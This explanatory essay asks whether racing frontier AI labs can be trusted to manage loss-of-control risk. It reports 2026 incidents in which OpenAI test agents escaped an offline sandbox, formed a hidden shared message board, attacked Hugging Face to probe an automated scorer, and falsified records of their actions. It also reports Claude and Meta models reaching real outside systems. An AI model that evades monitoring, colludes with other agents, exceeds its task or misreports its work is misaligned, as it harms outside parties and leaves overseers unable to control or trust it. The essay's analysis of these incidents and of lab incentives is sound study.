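# Can AI Labs That Race to Build Powerful Systems Be Trusted to Manage the Risk of Losing Control?

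## The question, its terms and the events of 2026

A handful of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems in the world, and the heads of several of them warn that people could lose control of such systems. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI compete for customers, money and researchers, and each gains by having a better model sooner than the others. Until the summer of 2026, whether the public could trust these companies to manage that danger was a fairly abstract question. Some of their systems are AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, using software much as a person would. That summer, three of the five companies disclosed that agents had broken into the computers of outside organisations during tests.

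The fear of losing control of AI is much older than the companies building it. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, as ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports. Norbert Wiener, who like Turing had no AI system to sell, gave a similar warning within the decade.

### Terms

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI systems at or near the highest level of capability, as the five above do. Capability acceleration means deliberately speeding up gains in those systems' capability, for instance by buying more computing power or handing more of the research to AI. Pacing means slowing those gains, without halting them, so that safety work can keep up. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described this idea in September when he wrote that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be".

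Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals and respect the limits that its developers intend. Failures can be small. For example, an agent told to make a program pass its tests may delete the tests. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that misalignment may not show until the system has more autonomy or capability.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, which can then do the same. Anthropic disclosed in June that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of its internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported. Neither milestone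 amounts to AI running the research by itself. Recursive self-improvement matters for alignment because a flawed system that designs its successor may pass on the flaw, and people then have less time to find it. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, told Nolan that it would be "insane" to hand over control under those conditions.

Loss of control is generally taken to mean that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the safety organisation Apollo Research, collected definitions from bills, official reports and research papers. The definitions differ over how intelligent the system has to be and whether people could ever get control back. A bill by two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would count a system that operates beyond the scope its operators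 intended, which has already happened many times. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities for AI safety, uses the term only for cases with "no clear path to regaining control", which have never occurred.

Stix and colleagues instead propose three degrees of loss of control, based on how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt. A deviation does some harm, but people can contain it fairly easily. Bounded loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is permanent and causes the most severe harm possible, such as human extinction. Stix and colleagues admit that the boundaries are inexact. The grading is still useful for 2026, because people on every side of the argument used "loss of control" for events of very different size.

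### Motivation, ability and credibility

Asking whether the public can trust a racing lab means asking three questions at once, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to all three.

The question covers labs' motivation, ability and credibility. Does a commitment to going faster weaken a lab's wish to manage the risk? Even if the wish survives, does the race take away the time and means to act on it? And should people outside a racing lab believe its warnings?

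Larkfield is an invented company whose founders started it because they feared loss of control, and they still do. Its safety team asks for ten weeks to test a new model. But a rival is about to release one and Larkfield's largest customer is threatening to switch, so the board allows four weeks, and the team gets through less than half of its tests. Larkfield passes on motivation but fails on ability. Its chief executive then publishes an essay warning that models of this kind are dangerous. The company gives up nothing by publishing it, and the essay also makes the product sound powerful to customers, so outside readers can't tell it from advertising. The warning therefore fails on credibility, even though it is sincere and may well be true.

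The distinction matters because the remedies differ. New leadership or legal liability for harm might help a lab that has stopped caring about the risk. Neither would do much for Larkfield, which needs its rivals to slow down too. A lab's good intentions don't help outside readers, who need either evidence that an insincere company would not have produced or an inspector with access to the company.

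### The first half of 2026 and the July intrusion

In February, before the year's main events, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported that twelve companies had published or updated safety frameworks during 2025. A safety framework is a lab's own policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. Most such measures were still voluntary. Testing models before release had also become harder, because models more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in them.

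On 7 April, according to Axios' chronology, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause development. That month, the US government barred two of Anthropic's newest models for a couple of weeks because it feared users could bypass their safeguards. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) points out that the government had to use export control law because the country had no AI-specific safety law.

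In July OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. It turned off some of the usual safeguards to see the most the models could do, and ran the test in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own and made it public on 16 July, without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. By then, agents had also gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's own research systems. Two days after the alarm, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible.

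The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to OpenAI's premises for six days in all. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had set up a shared message board and used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Some assigned work to others, and some noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined it anyway. Agents also worked on ways to falsify the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained falsified passages, all small.

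OpenAI's July statement had described models going after the solutions to the test, but METR concluded that the break-in at another company seemed mainly to be an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. They could already produce the expected answers by cheating, but they assumed that the scorer would check how they had got them. It did not, and OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the whole effort brought "no improvement on evaluation score".

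The best independent evidence about the incident came from METR, but OpenAI let its investigators in and decided what they could look into, which limits how far one can rely on this account. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to run its analysis. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, and METR stated that the report notes any removal important to its conclusions. The inquiry did not cover earlier incidents in training or the later break-in at OpenAI itself. There was so much material that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". They also admitted that, while drafting, they kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage other companies from letting investigators in. They stand by their conclusions, and they deserve credit for being candid about these limits.

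According to OpenAI, one of its teams noticed in late May that an agent was using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a related fault on 5 July either did not know what that team had seen or did not grasp what it meant. They fixed what they had found, and the tests resumed. This looks like a failure of ability more than of motivation, since staff had noticed the problem but the warning did not get through. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether haste contributed. Afterwards the company locked away the model mainly responsible, delayed some of its training runs and promised closer monitoring.

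### Similar cases at Anthropic and Meta

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, a Claude model had gained access to the real systems of outside organisations, and three organisations were affected in all. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, attributes the incidents chiefly to a mistake in the set-up. Anthropic's instructions had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environments, had left the connection open. Anthropic therefore classed the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure.

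This reading is convenient for Anthropic but mostly persuasive, because a model that has good reason to think a target is fictional defies nobody by attacking it. It fits the oldest of the three models less well, because that model recognised that its target was real and carried on. A newer model first suspected that it was on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation after all. The newest stopped when it found evidence that its target was real. Anthropic was somewhat encouraged by this progression from oldest to newest, but cautioned that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

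In the first week of August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another company's service during testing. Irregular was again the testing partner. Its spokesperson said the case was the same environment problem that Anthropic had already disclosed, and denied that it involved a "sophisticated cyber action", according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company contains its models and who there authorises tests with reduced safeguards.

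All of these events are deviations on the scale that Stix and colleagues propose. People contained them, and the damage was modest. According to ABC7, some observers pointed out that people had switched off some of the guardrails at OpenAI and Anthropic beforehand. So the incidents do not show that a catastrophe is near.

These events changed the debate for other reasons. Until July, a sceptic could say that loss of control had appeared only in essays and artificial experiments. Then hundreds of agents cooperated, against their developer's intentions, to attack a company that had nothing to do with the test. This happened inside a lab, with a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a policy that governs only releases would not have caught it. The labs were also slow to see what their own systems were doing. Hugging Face noticed the intruders before OpenAI did, and Anthropic's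 earliest case went back to April. OpenAI called the July events a "warning shot", and one of the outside investigators wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that it "might be the last one we get".

### From the petition to the September quarrel

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading labs published a petition asking the US government to help develop the means to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. On 4 September state legislators who had led the passage of three state laws on frontier AI safety also called for action, in a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published. They urged the labs to coordinate on the pace of development without waiting for anyone else.

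The labs' products kept improving in the meantime. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. On 6 September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. That day Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, congratulated OpenAI on the model with the words "AGI has arrived" and promised 400,000 more of the processors that run such systems, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that matches or surpasses people across most kinds of intellectual work. On 8 September OpenAI announced that a stronger, unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

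Later that month, safety researchers resigned from Anthropic and publicly explained why. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for a joint slowdown, which Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed. President Donald Trump called the alarm "a hoax", and Huang dismissed the risks as overblown. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said that the United States could not pause because China would not. Hsiao (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* that Chinese state media described the proposal as a strategy to contain China and that European governments said halting AI was not an option.

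### Four positions

These disputes involve four views of the racing labs. The first is that racing makes labs less cautious, because people whose company depends on speed gradually come to want less safety or persuade themselves that they already have enough. The second is that careful labs must stay at the frontier, because otherwise less careful companies or authoritarian states will lead. Amodei took roughly this position in January. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes* reported his argument that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

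A third view is that warning about risk lets labs release powerful systems sooner, because those that find and publicise dangers early can build the safeguards and win the trust they need. The fourth is that the warnings are doomerism and do harm by frightening people away from a useful technology and inviting bad regulation. People use "doomerism" to mean different things. Amodei also warned against it in his January essay, alongside dismissiveness about the risks, but he takes seriously the possibility that AI could end humanity. Huang called that idea "complete nonsense" in the interview that became Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026).

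## The case that racing weakens the motive for caution

Jacob Coxon, the best-known insider to argue that racing erodes caution, announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic. Coxon, who is 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working to make AI systems more capable, not researching safety. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms people at nearly every kind of intellectual work.

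Coxon criticized OpenAI and Anthropic for different reasons in a thread that CTech's *Gambling with our lives* reprints at length. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while those at Anthropic understand the stakes well but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. The first complaint is a familiar one about companies in a hurry, but the second is harder to answer. Anthropic is hurrying because it fears a badly built superintelligence, so teaching its staff more about the danger would not help.

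He called accepting the race a "hubristic gamble". He argued that trying to solve alignment at top speed "should require extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available", and he thought better ones existed. He believed the attack on Hugging Face had made pacing agreements between American labs more achievable, but that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

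In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what comes next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he did not call the safety work at either company fake. He had been at Anthropic for only four months. His testimony is therefore good evidence of what his colleagues believed and the pressure they felt, but it contains no example of Anthropic cutting corners.

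Jacob Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares in the company vested, so he had no stake in talking up its value, although he still held shares in OpenAI. He did gain an audience from his post, which drew more than 115 million views within about a day, and the speaker of the New York City Council asked him to testify at a hearing on 5 October, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

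### Agreement from inside, and more departures

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly to Coxon that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to have one. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes Samuel Marks, who leads one of Anthropic's oversight teams: "In general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

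Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate of something that has never happened, so nobody can check it against past cases. It is high but not extreme. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, compares it with a 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers. The typical respondent gave a 10% chance that people would lose control of advanced AI, causing extinction or something similarly severe. Hubinger's estimate is more pessimistic than the survey's, which had no deadline and included outcomes short of extinction.

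Joe Benton led Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which worked on how people can supervise AI that is smarter than they are. On 11 September he explained that he had left "to hold AI companies accountable". In a passage quoted by AP's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures* (2026), he wrote that many safety researchers at the labs want to do right but "feel their companies are trapped in a race to build superintelligence". They may take part in enormous harm if they carry on, but less conscientious people take their place if they stop.

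Benton joined METR, the evaluator that investigated the July intrusion. So did Josh Engels, who had worked on safety at Google DeepMind and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. 刘 (2026), a Chinese business reporter, gives both men's reasons in *一边警告AI失控一边继续训练*. Benton thought that AI companies invested too little in safety and disclosed too little. He argued that a company could lose control of its systems without the public hearing of it, and that outsiders knew of the Hugging Face attack only because the agents had got out onto the public internet. Engels had long put the chance of losing control of AI above 20%, and he thought that nobody yet knew how to make AI safe enough for recursive self-improvement. He said there were "no adults in the room" and saw everyone in the industry as swept along by capital and competition.

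A second DeepMind researcher, Bilal Chughtai, resigned at about the same time and warned that progress in AI might be outpacing alignment research (Kanchwala, 2026, *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*). Critics have interests too. METR gains influence if the public decides that labs need outside inspectors, and Benton and Engels now work there. But both had spent their careers on this problem before joining METR, so the move looks more like a result of their beliefs than a cause.

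All of these people describe pressure, which could stop a lab from acting on its motives without changing them. That would be a problem of ability. To show that racing weakens the motive itself, one has to explain how it changes an organisation's priorities and its people's judgement. There are several possible mechanisms, and the evidence for them varies widely in quality.

### Money and release dates

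Training a frontier model takes enormous sums, which investors provide because they expect products. Nolan reported in September that Anthropic had filed confidentially in June to go public and might be worth close to $2 trillion, while OpenAI was preparing an offering that would value it at more than $1 trillion. Employees are paid partly in shares, so a delay that loses the company its lead over rivals also loses money for the researcher who asked for it and for that researcher's colleagues.

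Release dates also draw people's time away from safety work. The engineers who could build better monitoring are often the ones who could get the next model out, and both jobs need the same chips. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed the general problem in a 1991 paper on employees who have more than one task. If an employer can measure one task and not the other, strong rewards for the measurable task draw effort away from the other, even when the employer values both. Capability is easy to measure through benchmark scores, revenue and launch dates. Safety work is harder to measure because, when it succeeds, usually nothing happens, and a lab that did no safety work could have the same result in a lucky year.

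Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety there "has taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). Two years later, Marks, writing from inside Anthropic, cited commercial pressure as one reason companies keep building systems they fear.

Racing can weaken a lab's motive for caution even if nobody there cares less about safety. It changes what the lab rewards, and an organisation's motives are hard to tell apart from what it rewards. This effect has limits. A company that sells shares to the public has to describe its risks in the prospectus, perhaps including existential ones, and investors can sue over any it hides. It is also bad for business if a lab's AI attacks a stranger's servers. Labs therefore have good financial reason to prevent accidents that customers and courts would notice quickly,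 but much less reason to spend money on a danger that may be years away, might leave no survivors to sue and would fall mostly on people outside the lab.

### Who leaves and who stays

If cautious people leave because they find the work intolerable, those who remain will be less cautious on average, even if no individual has changed. The September departures fit this pattern. CNN (2026) reported that Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, had left earlier in the year with a letter about how hard it was "to truly let our values govern our actions". Sharma gave no specifics, and Anthropic pointed out that he had not been its head of safety.

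Alex Turner's case shows how the sorting can work. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he describes spending months trying to stop Google from signing an AI deal with the Pentagon. He lobbied one of the company's most senior scientists over lunch, wrote a framework that nobody evaluated and messaged the chief executive. Google signed, and Turner left. The dispute was over military use, not loss of control. But when someone objects, fails and leaves, the company loses any objections that person would have raised later, and colleagues can see that the first one failed.

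The evidence for selection is still thin. A few resignations at companies with thousands of employees do not show that staff have become less cautious on average, especially since the press covers people who leave over safety but not those who join because of it. Some cautious employees also move to another lab, which weakens caution at the first but strengthens it at the second. Leike went straight from OpenAI to Anthropic, and Coxon had made the same move partly because of Anthropic's reputation for taking safety seriously. Departures can also add new companies to the race. A group that left OpenAI founded Anthropic, and The Algorithmic Bridge, a commentary site, describes the whole industry as a chain of companies, each founded to stop an earlier one from winning.

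The other half of the argument is that labs promote people who worry less, but the little evidence there is points against this. If it were true, senior staff should worry less than junior staff, and Marks reports the opposite. His report is an impression of people he happens to know, not a survey. Taken at face value, though, it suggests that labs do not select for low concern, and they may instead select for willingness to keep building while concerned. A researcher who thinks the risk is 15% can rise at a frontier lab if they also think the company must press on, but they will have a short career there, by choice or not, if they conclude that the company must stop.

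### Believing what one is paid to believe

People in a race may also come to sincerely believe whatever lets them continue. The best experiments on this come from bargaining. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) used the papers from a real Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000. Students worked in pairs, one as plaintiff and one as defendant, and both read the same 27 pages of evidence. They had half an hour to agree on a settlement, with $1 of real money at stake for every $10,000 in the case, and delay cost both of them money. If they failed to agree, the pair's payments were based on the $30,560 that a real judge had awarded after reading the same papers.

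Before bargaining, each student privately guessed the judge's award and earned a bonus for coming within $5,000, so wishful thinking could only lose them money. When pairs learned their roles before reading the evidence, the plaintiffs' guesses exceeded the defendants' by about $18,500 on average, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When pairs learned their roles after reading, their guesses differed by about $6,900, and only 6% failed to settle. Since everyone read the same evidence and had the same reason to be accurate, the difference must come largely from how people read once they know which side they are on.

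Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, reviewed attempts to remove the bias. Warning students about the bias did not narrow the gap, although it led them to expect the bias in their opponents. Making students list the weaknesses in their own case cut the gap from about $21,800 to $4,700, and the share of failed negotiations from 35% to 4%. The review also found the bias outside the laboratory. In Pennsylvania, teachers' unions and school boards each listed the nearby districts they considered comparable for setting pay, and average salaries on the unions' lists were $711 higher. Strikes were more common where the two lists differed more.

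Auditors are a closer parallel to a lab's safety staff, since their job is to give an honest verdict on the organisation that pays them. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes an experiment in which students valued a fictional company as auditors for either its buyer or its seller. They then privately estimated its true value, with a reward for accuracy. The private estimates of the sellers' auditors were on average 30% higher than those of the buyers' auditors. In a second study, 139 professional auditors judged several accounting cases. They were about 30% more likely to approve a company's accounts when they imagined working for the company than when they imagined working for an outside party.

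In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment with 473 of these plants. In a randomly chosen half, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less. Many of the auditors working under the usual system probably knew that their figures were wrong, so the study is better evidence about incentives than about sincere belief. It suggests that the bias in a safety report depends heavily on who hires and pays the person writing it.

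Nobody has run such an experiment on lab employees, so it is unclear how far the results apply to them. The bias could be stronger in labs, because the students had held their roles for minutes and stood to win a few dollars, whereas a lab researcher may have years of work, most of their friends and a fortune in shares tied to one answer. The evidence on AI risk is also far more ambiguous than the evidence about a traffic accident, which makes it easier to read in a self-serving way. On the other hand, labs employ people whose whole job is to look for weaknesses in the company's case, which is close to the remedy that worked in the experiment.

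The experiments undercut the common defence that researchers never think about the share price when they judge a model. Researchers may say this truthfully, as the students could have about their few dollars, and still be biased, because the bias affects how people weigh evidence without their noticing. The same applies to the labs' opponents, including a chipmaker's chief executive who considers the risks overblown and an evaluator who concludes that more evaluation is needed.

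If racing makes labs less cautious, the obvious place to look for evidence is in their assessments of their own models. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research organisation FAR.AI, complained in The Cognitive Revolution's *AI in the AM* (2026) that when companies assess their own models, somehow "no model is ever high risk". He exaggerates, since in 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic put models into categories that required stricter safeguards, even though this burdened them. But he is right about the incentive, because a company that writes and marks its own test loses money if the model fails.

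The bias may do more harm in beliefs about other people. Hardly anyone at Anthropic seems to have concluded that superintelligence is safe. The convenient belief there would be that rivals will race whatever Anthropic does and that superintelligence would be safest in Anthropic's hands. Coxon told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which helped to justify pushing ahead. The convenient belief flatters those who hold it and is hard to test from inside one company. It may still be correct, even if people have a motive for holding it.

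### Later

A lab can also intend to be careful but keep putting it off. *Procrastination and Obedience* (1991), by the economist George Akerlof, explains this kind of delay through his own failure to send a box of clothes from India to a friend. Every morning for more than eight months, he decided to send it the next day. He meant to send it, but the effort always seemed slightly greater today than it would be tomorrow.

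Suppose a thorough round of safety work would take a lab 100 units of effort, but seems 5% larger if it has to be done this week. Each week of delay adds 2 units of expected harm, measured on the same scale. Putting the work off for a week seems to save 5 units of effort and adds only 2 units of harm, so the lab waits. It will keep waiting as long as the apparent saving is greater than the harm from one more week. After fifty weeks, the delay has added 100 units of expected harm, as much as the effort the work would have taken, and the lab still faces the same comparison. No single decision looks reckless. A race increases the apparent saving because a rival's launch makes this week's effort unusually vivid, and another launch is nearly always coming.

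Diane Vaughan found a related pattern in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. Engineers had seen damage to the booster seals on earlier shuttle flights. Each safe return made the damage seem more normal, until the organisation treated it as an acceptable risk. Vaughan argued that nobody had knowingly traded lives for the schedule. OpenAI's staff did something similar before the July intrusion, when they fixed the one fault they had found and resumed the tests.

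The labs' central plan for alignment also encourages delay. Nolan reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic hope more powerful models will work out how to make future models safe. They may be right, since better tools speed up research, but the plan always gives them a reason to leave the hardest work until the next model is ready. The same week that Jakub Pachocki warned that no lab could responsibly keep scaling at full speed "for much longer", OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra. Pachocki also favoured a voluntary slowdown and binding rules, and OpenAI had paused part of its development over the summer, so the deferral was not total. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether labs are really approaching a limit or whether the limit will keep moving with each model, at least until a lab reaches one and stops.

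### Does concern count if conduct stays the same?

An obvious objection is that many of the people who warn most loudly about the risk work at the labs. If racing wore away concern, the labs should by now be full of people who think everything is fine. David Krueger, one of the labs' harsher critics, told Canadian parliamentarians that it is "demonstrably false" that the warnings are a corporate publicity stunt, since the worry is older than the companies. According to the testimony on openparliament.ca, he also described the chief executives as desperate for something to step in and defuse the race.

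The reply succeeds against the crude version of the argument. Racing has not stopped Hubinger or Marks from caring, and it has not made Coxon less candid. But Krueger went on to say that the companies continue anyway because of the "desire to make tons of money" and the thought that somebody else will do it if they don't. It is therefore still unclear whether this kind of worry is a motive for caution at all.

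People can fear a danger without being moved to act on that fear, as some smokers do. But a lab that fears disaster and builds anyway may still have a real motive for caution. Even a strong motive can be outweighed by a stronger one, or by a belief that acting alone would achieve nothing. The board of Larkfield, the invented company that allowed four weeks of tests instead of ten, might gladly have waited if its rival had waited too. Benton describes colleagues who feel trapped in this way.

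A better test is to look at choices that the race does not force on a lab. Rules that bind every competitor are the clearest case, because a company that wants to be careful but fears falling behind should welcome them. Yet Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states, Axios reported. OpenAI might answer that a state law does not bind Chinese labs, or that the bills were badly drafted. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, said that it was working on safeguards that governments had yet to require, including a formal policy for reporting serious incidents. Still, the race explains this lobbying much less well than it explains a rushed release. Disclosure is a similar case, since telling the public about an incident takes little time away from training. Anthropic has promised to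 "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026), but what matters is whether it does so.

Concern about AI can also make a lab less careful. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who considers superintelligence a fairy tale, argues that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race tend to care less about the damage they "inflict along the way". He has no measurements to support this observation, but Coxon, who believes in superintelligence and fears it, said much the same about Anthropic. If they are right, fear may lead a lab to go faster, and outsiders can infer very little about whether a company will slow down from a researcher's sincere alarm.

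## The case that safety-minded labs should stay at the frontier

Anthropic's leaders accept that commercial pressure pushes labs towards carelessness. They build frontier models anyway, because they think the world would be in greater danger if only less careful companies built them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the company's aim as making AI safer across the whole industry than it would have been without Anthropic. Nobody can observe what its rivals would have done in that case, so the argument depends on guesses.

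The argument has four premises. Somebody will build powerful AI whatever the careful lab does. A careful builder is safer than a careless one. Researchers need frontier models to learn how to make them safe. And a lab that succeeds commercially gains influence over its rivals and over the law.

### The four premises

Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for weeks. He assumes that somebody will build it. His January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, called humanity's passage through this period "both turbulent and inevitable", and in November he still thought that stopping or pausing was "both infeasible and undesirable". The case for staying at the frontier also requires that rivals would build powerful AI nearly as soon without Anthropic. If Anthropic's withdrawal delayed it by five years, the world would have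 five more years to prepare, and withdrawing might be the better choice.

Amodei argues that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well the developer can see what is going on inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice". The July intrusion partly supports his view, since a more careful company could have fixed the faulty test and followed up on the early warning. It is less clear that care would be enough with a system that understands its tests better than the people running them.

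The premise about research comes mainly from Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which compares work on the alignment of early models to studying human psychology through "experiments on bacteria" and calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". This shows that safety researchers need access to frontier models, but a law or a contract could give them that access without their having to work for a company that builds the models. METR's investigators, for example, learned a good deal about OpenAI's agents in six days on the company's premises. However, outsiders currently need a lab's permission, and some questions require training models in several ways and comparing the results, which costs more than most outside groups can afford. If today's models do offer so much insight, that is also a reason to study them for longer before training their successors.

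Amodei calls influence over rivals the race to the top, and his main example is recruitment. Many of the thousands of people Anthropic has tried to hire were attracted by some responsible practice, and he asks those who accept to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, likes this mechanism but sees a flaw in it. He points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic may name whatever practice they think the company wants to hear about, which would give rivals a false idea of what attracts talent.

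In September a rival publicly followed Anthropic's lead. Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators with employee-like access, and the same day Altman called this "a great idea" and promised that OpenAI would "do the same" (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). OpenAI may already have been moving that way, since METR had published its account of OpenAI's agents less than three weeks earlier and Altman wrote that OpenAI had been discussing the pace of development for weeks. Even a critique of the strategy on the forum LessWrong, *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), concedes that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices and that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy.

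Anthropic has used that influence to support laws in California, New York and Illinois that make developers more open about safety. In June it also promised "substantial financial backing" for its own proposals on testing and job losses. A research institute could have written the same proposals but would have struggled to pay for the campaign. However, revenue buys influence for every lab, including OpenAI, which has tried to weaken bills that would require outside audits.

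### Getting there first or setting an example

These premises support two strategies that people often confuse. The first is for a careful lab to try to reach powerful AI before its rivals, on the premise that it is the safest builder. The second is for the lab to become successful and admired so that it can change how its rivals behave, which doesn't require reaching powerful AI first.

Amodei describes his strategy, the race to the top, as setting an example rather than rushing to finish a safe system before somebody else finishes an unsafe one. He admits to a tension, because a company in the lead can do more to pull others upwards but "being ahead also accelerates the field". He also says that the strategy works to some extent from behind, and Mowshowitz bases an objection on this. If Anthropic can set an example from second place, it is hard to see why it should lead, since leading draws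 rivals into both the race to the top and the race to superintelligence.

Scott Alexander, a blogger with many readers in AI safety, would prefer a pause that every government and company joins. Failing that, he favours a plan that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, summarises and attacks in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). Under this plan, companies that take alignment seriously would widen their lead now. When AI is about to become extremely dangerous, they would agree to pause among themselves and put all their effort into making one system as safe as possible, then release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up.

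This plan works only if the lab has a substantial lead. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that extra monitoring and delay are expensive, so labs can afford them only if they are ahead of their competitors and have some market power. Mechanize, an AI start-up, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent. But a lab that is one month ahead can wait only about one month, and CA23 expects Anthropic's lead to be shorter than that. The lab must also be willing to wait when the time comes. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, lists "capability restraint" among the main requirements for safe development, along with progress on safety and good estimates of risk. He works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, six months before Amodei called for pacing.

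### From limited rules to pacing

In January, Amodei recommended that governments adopt only limited rules while people gathered evidence. He thought governments would have to act eventually, but he warned that regulation can destroy economic value and often backfires. He left room for "much more significant action" if there was stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger". He already thought AI might be only one or two years from building its own successor without human help.

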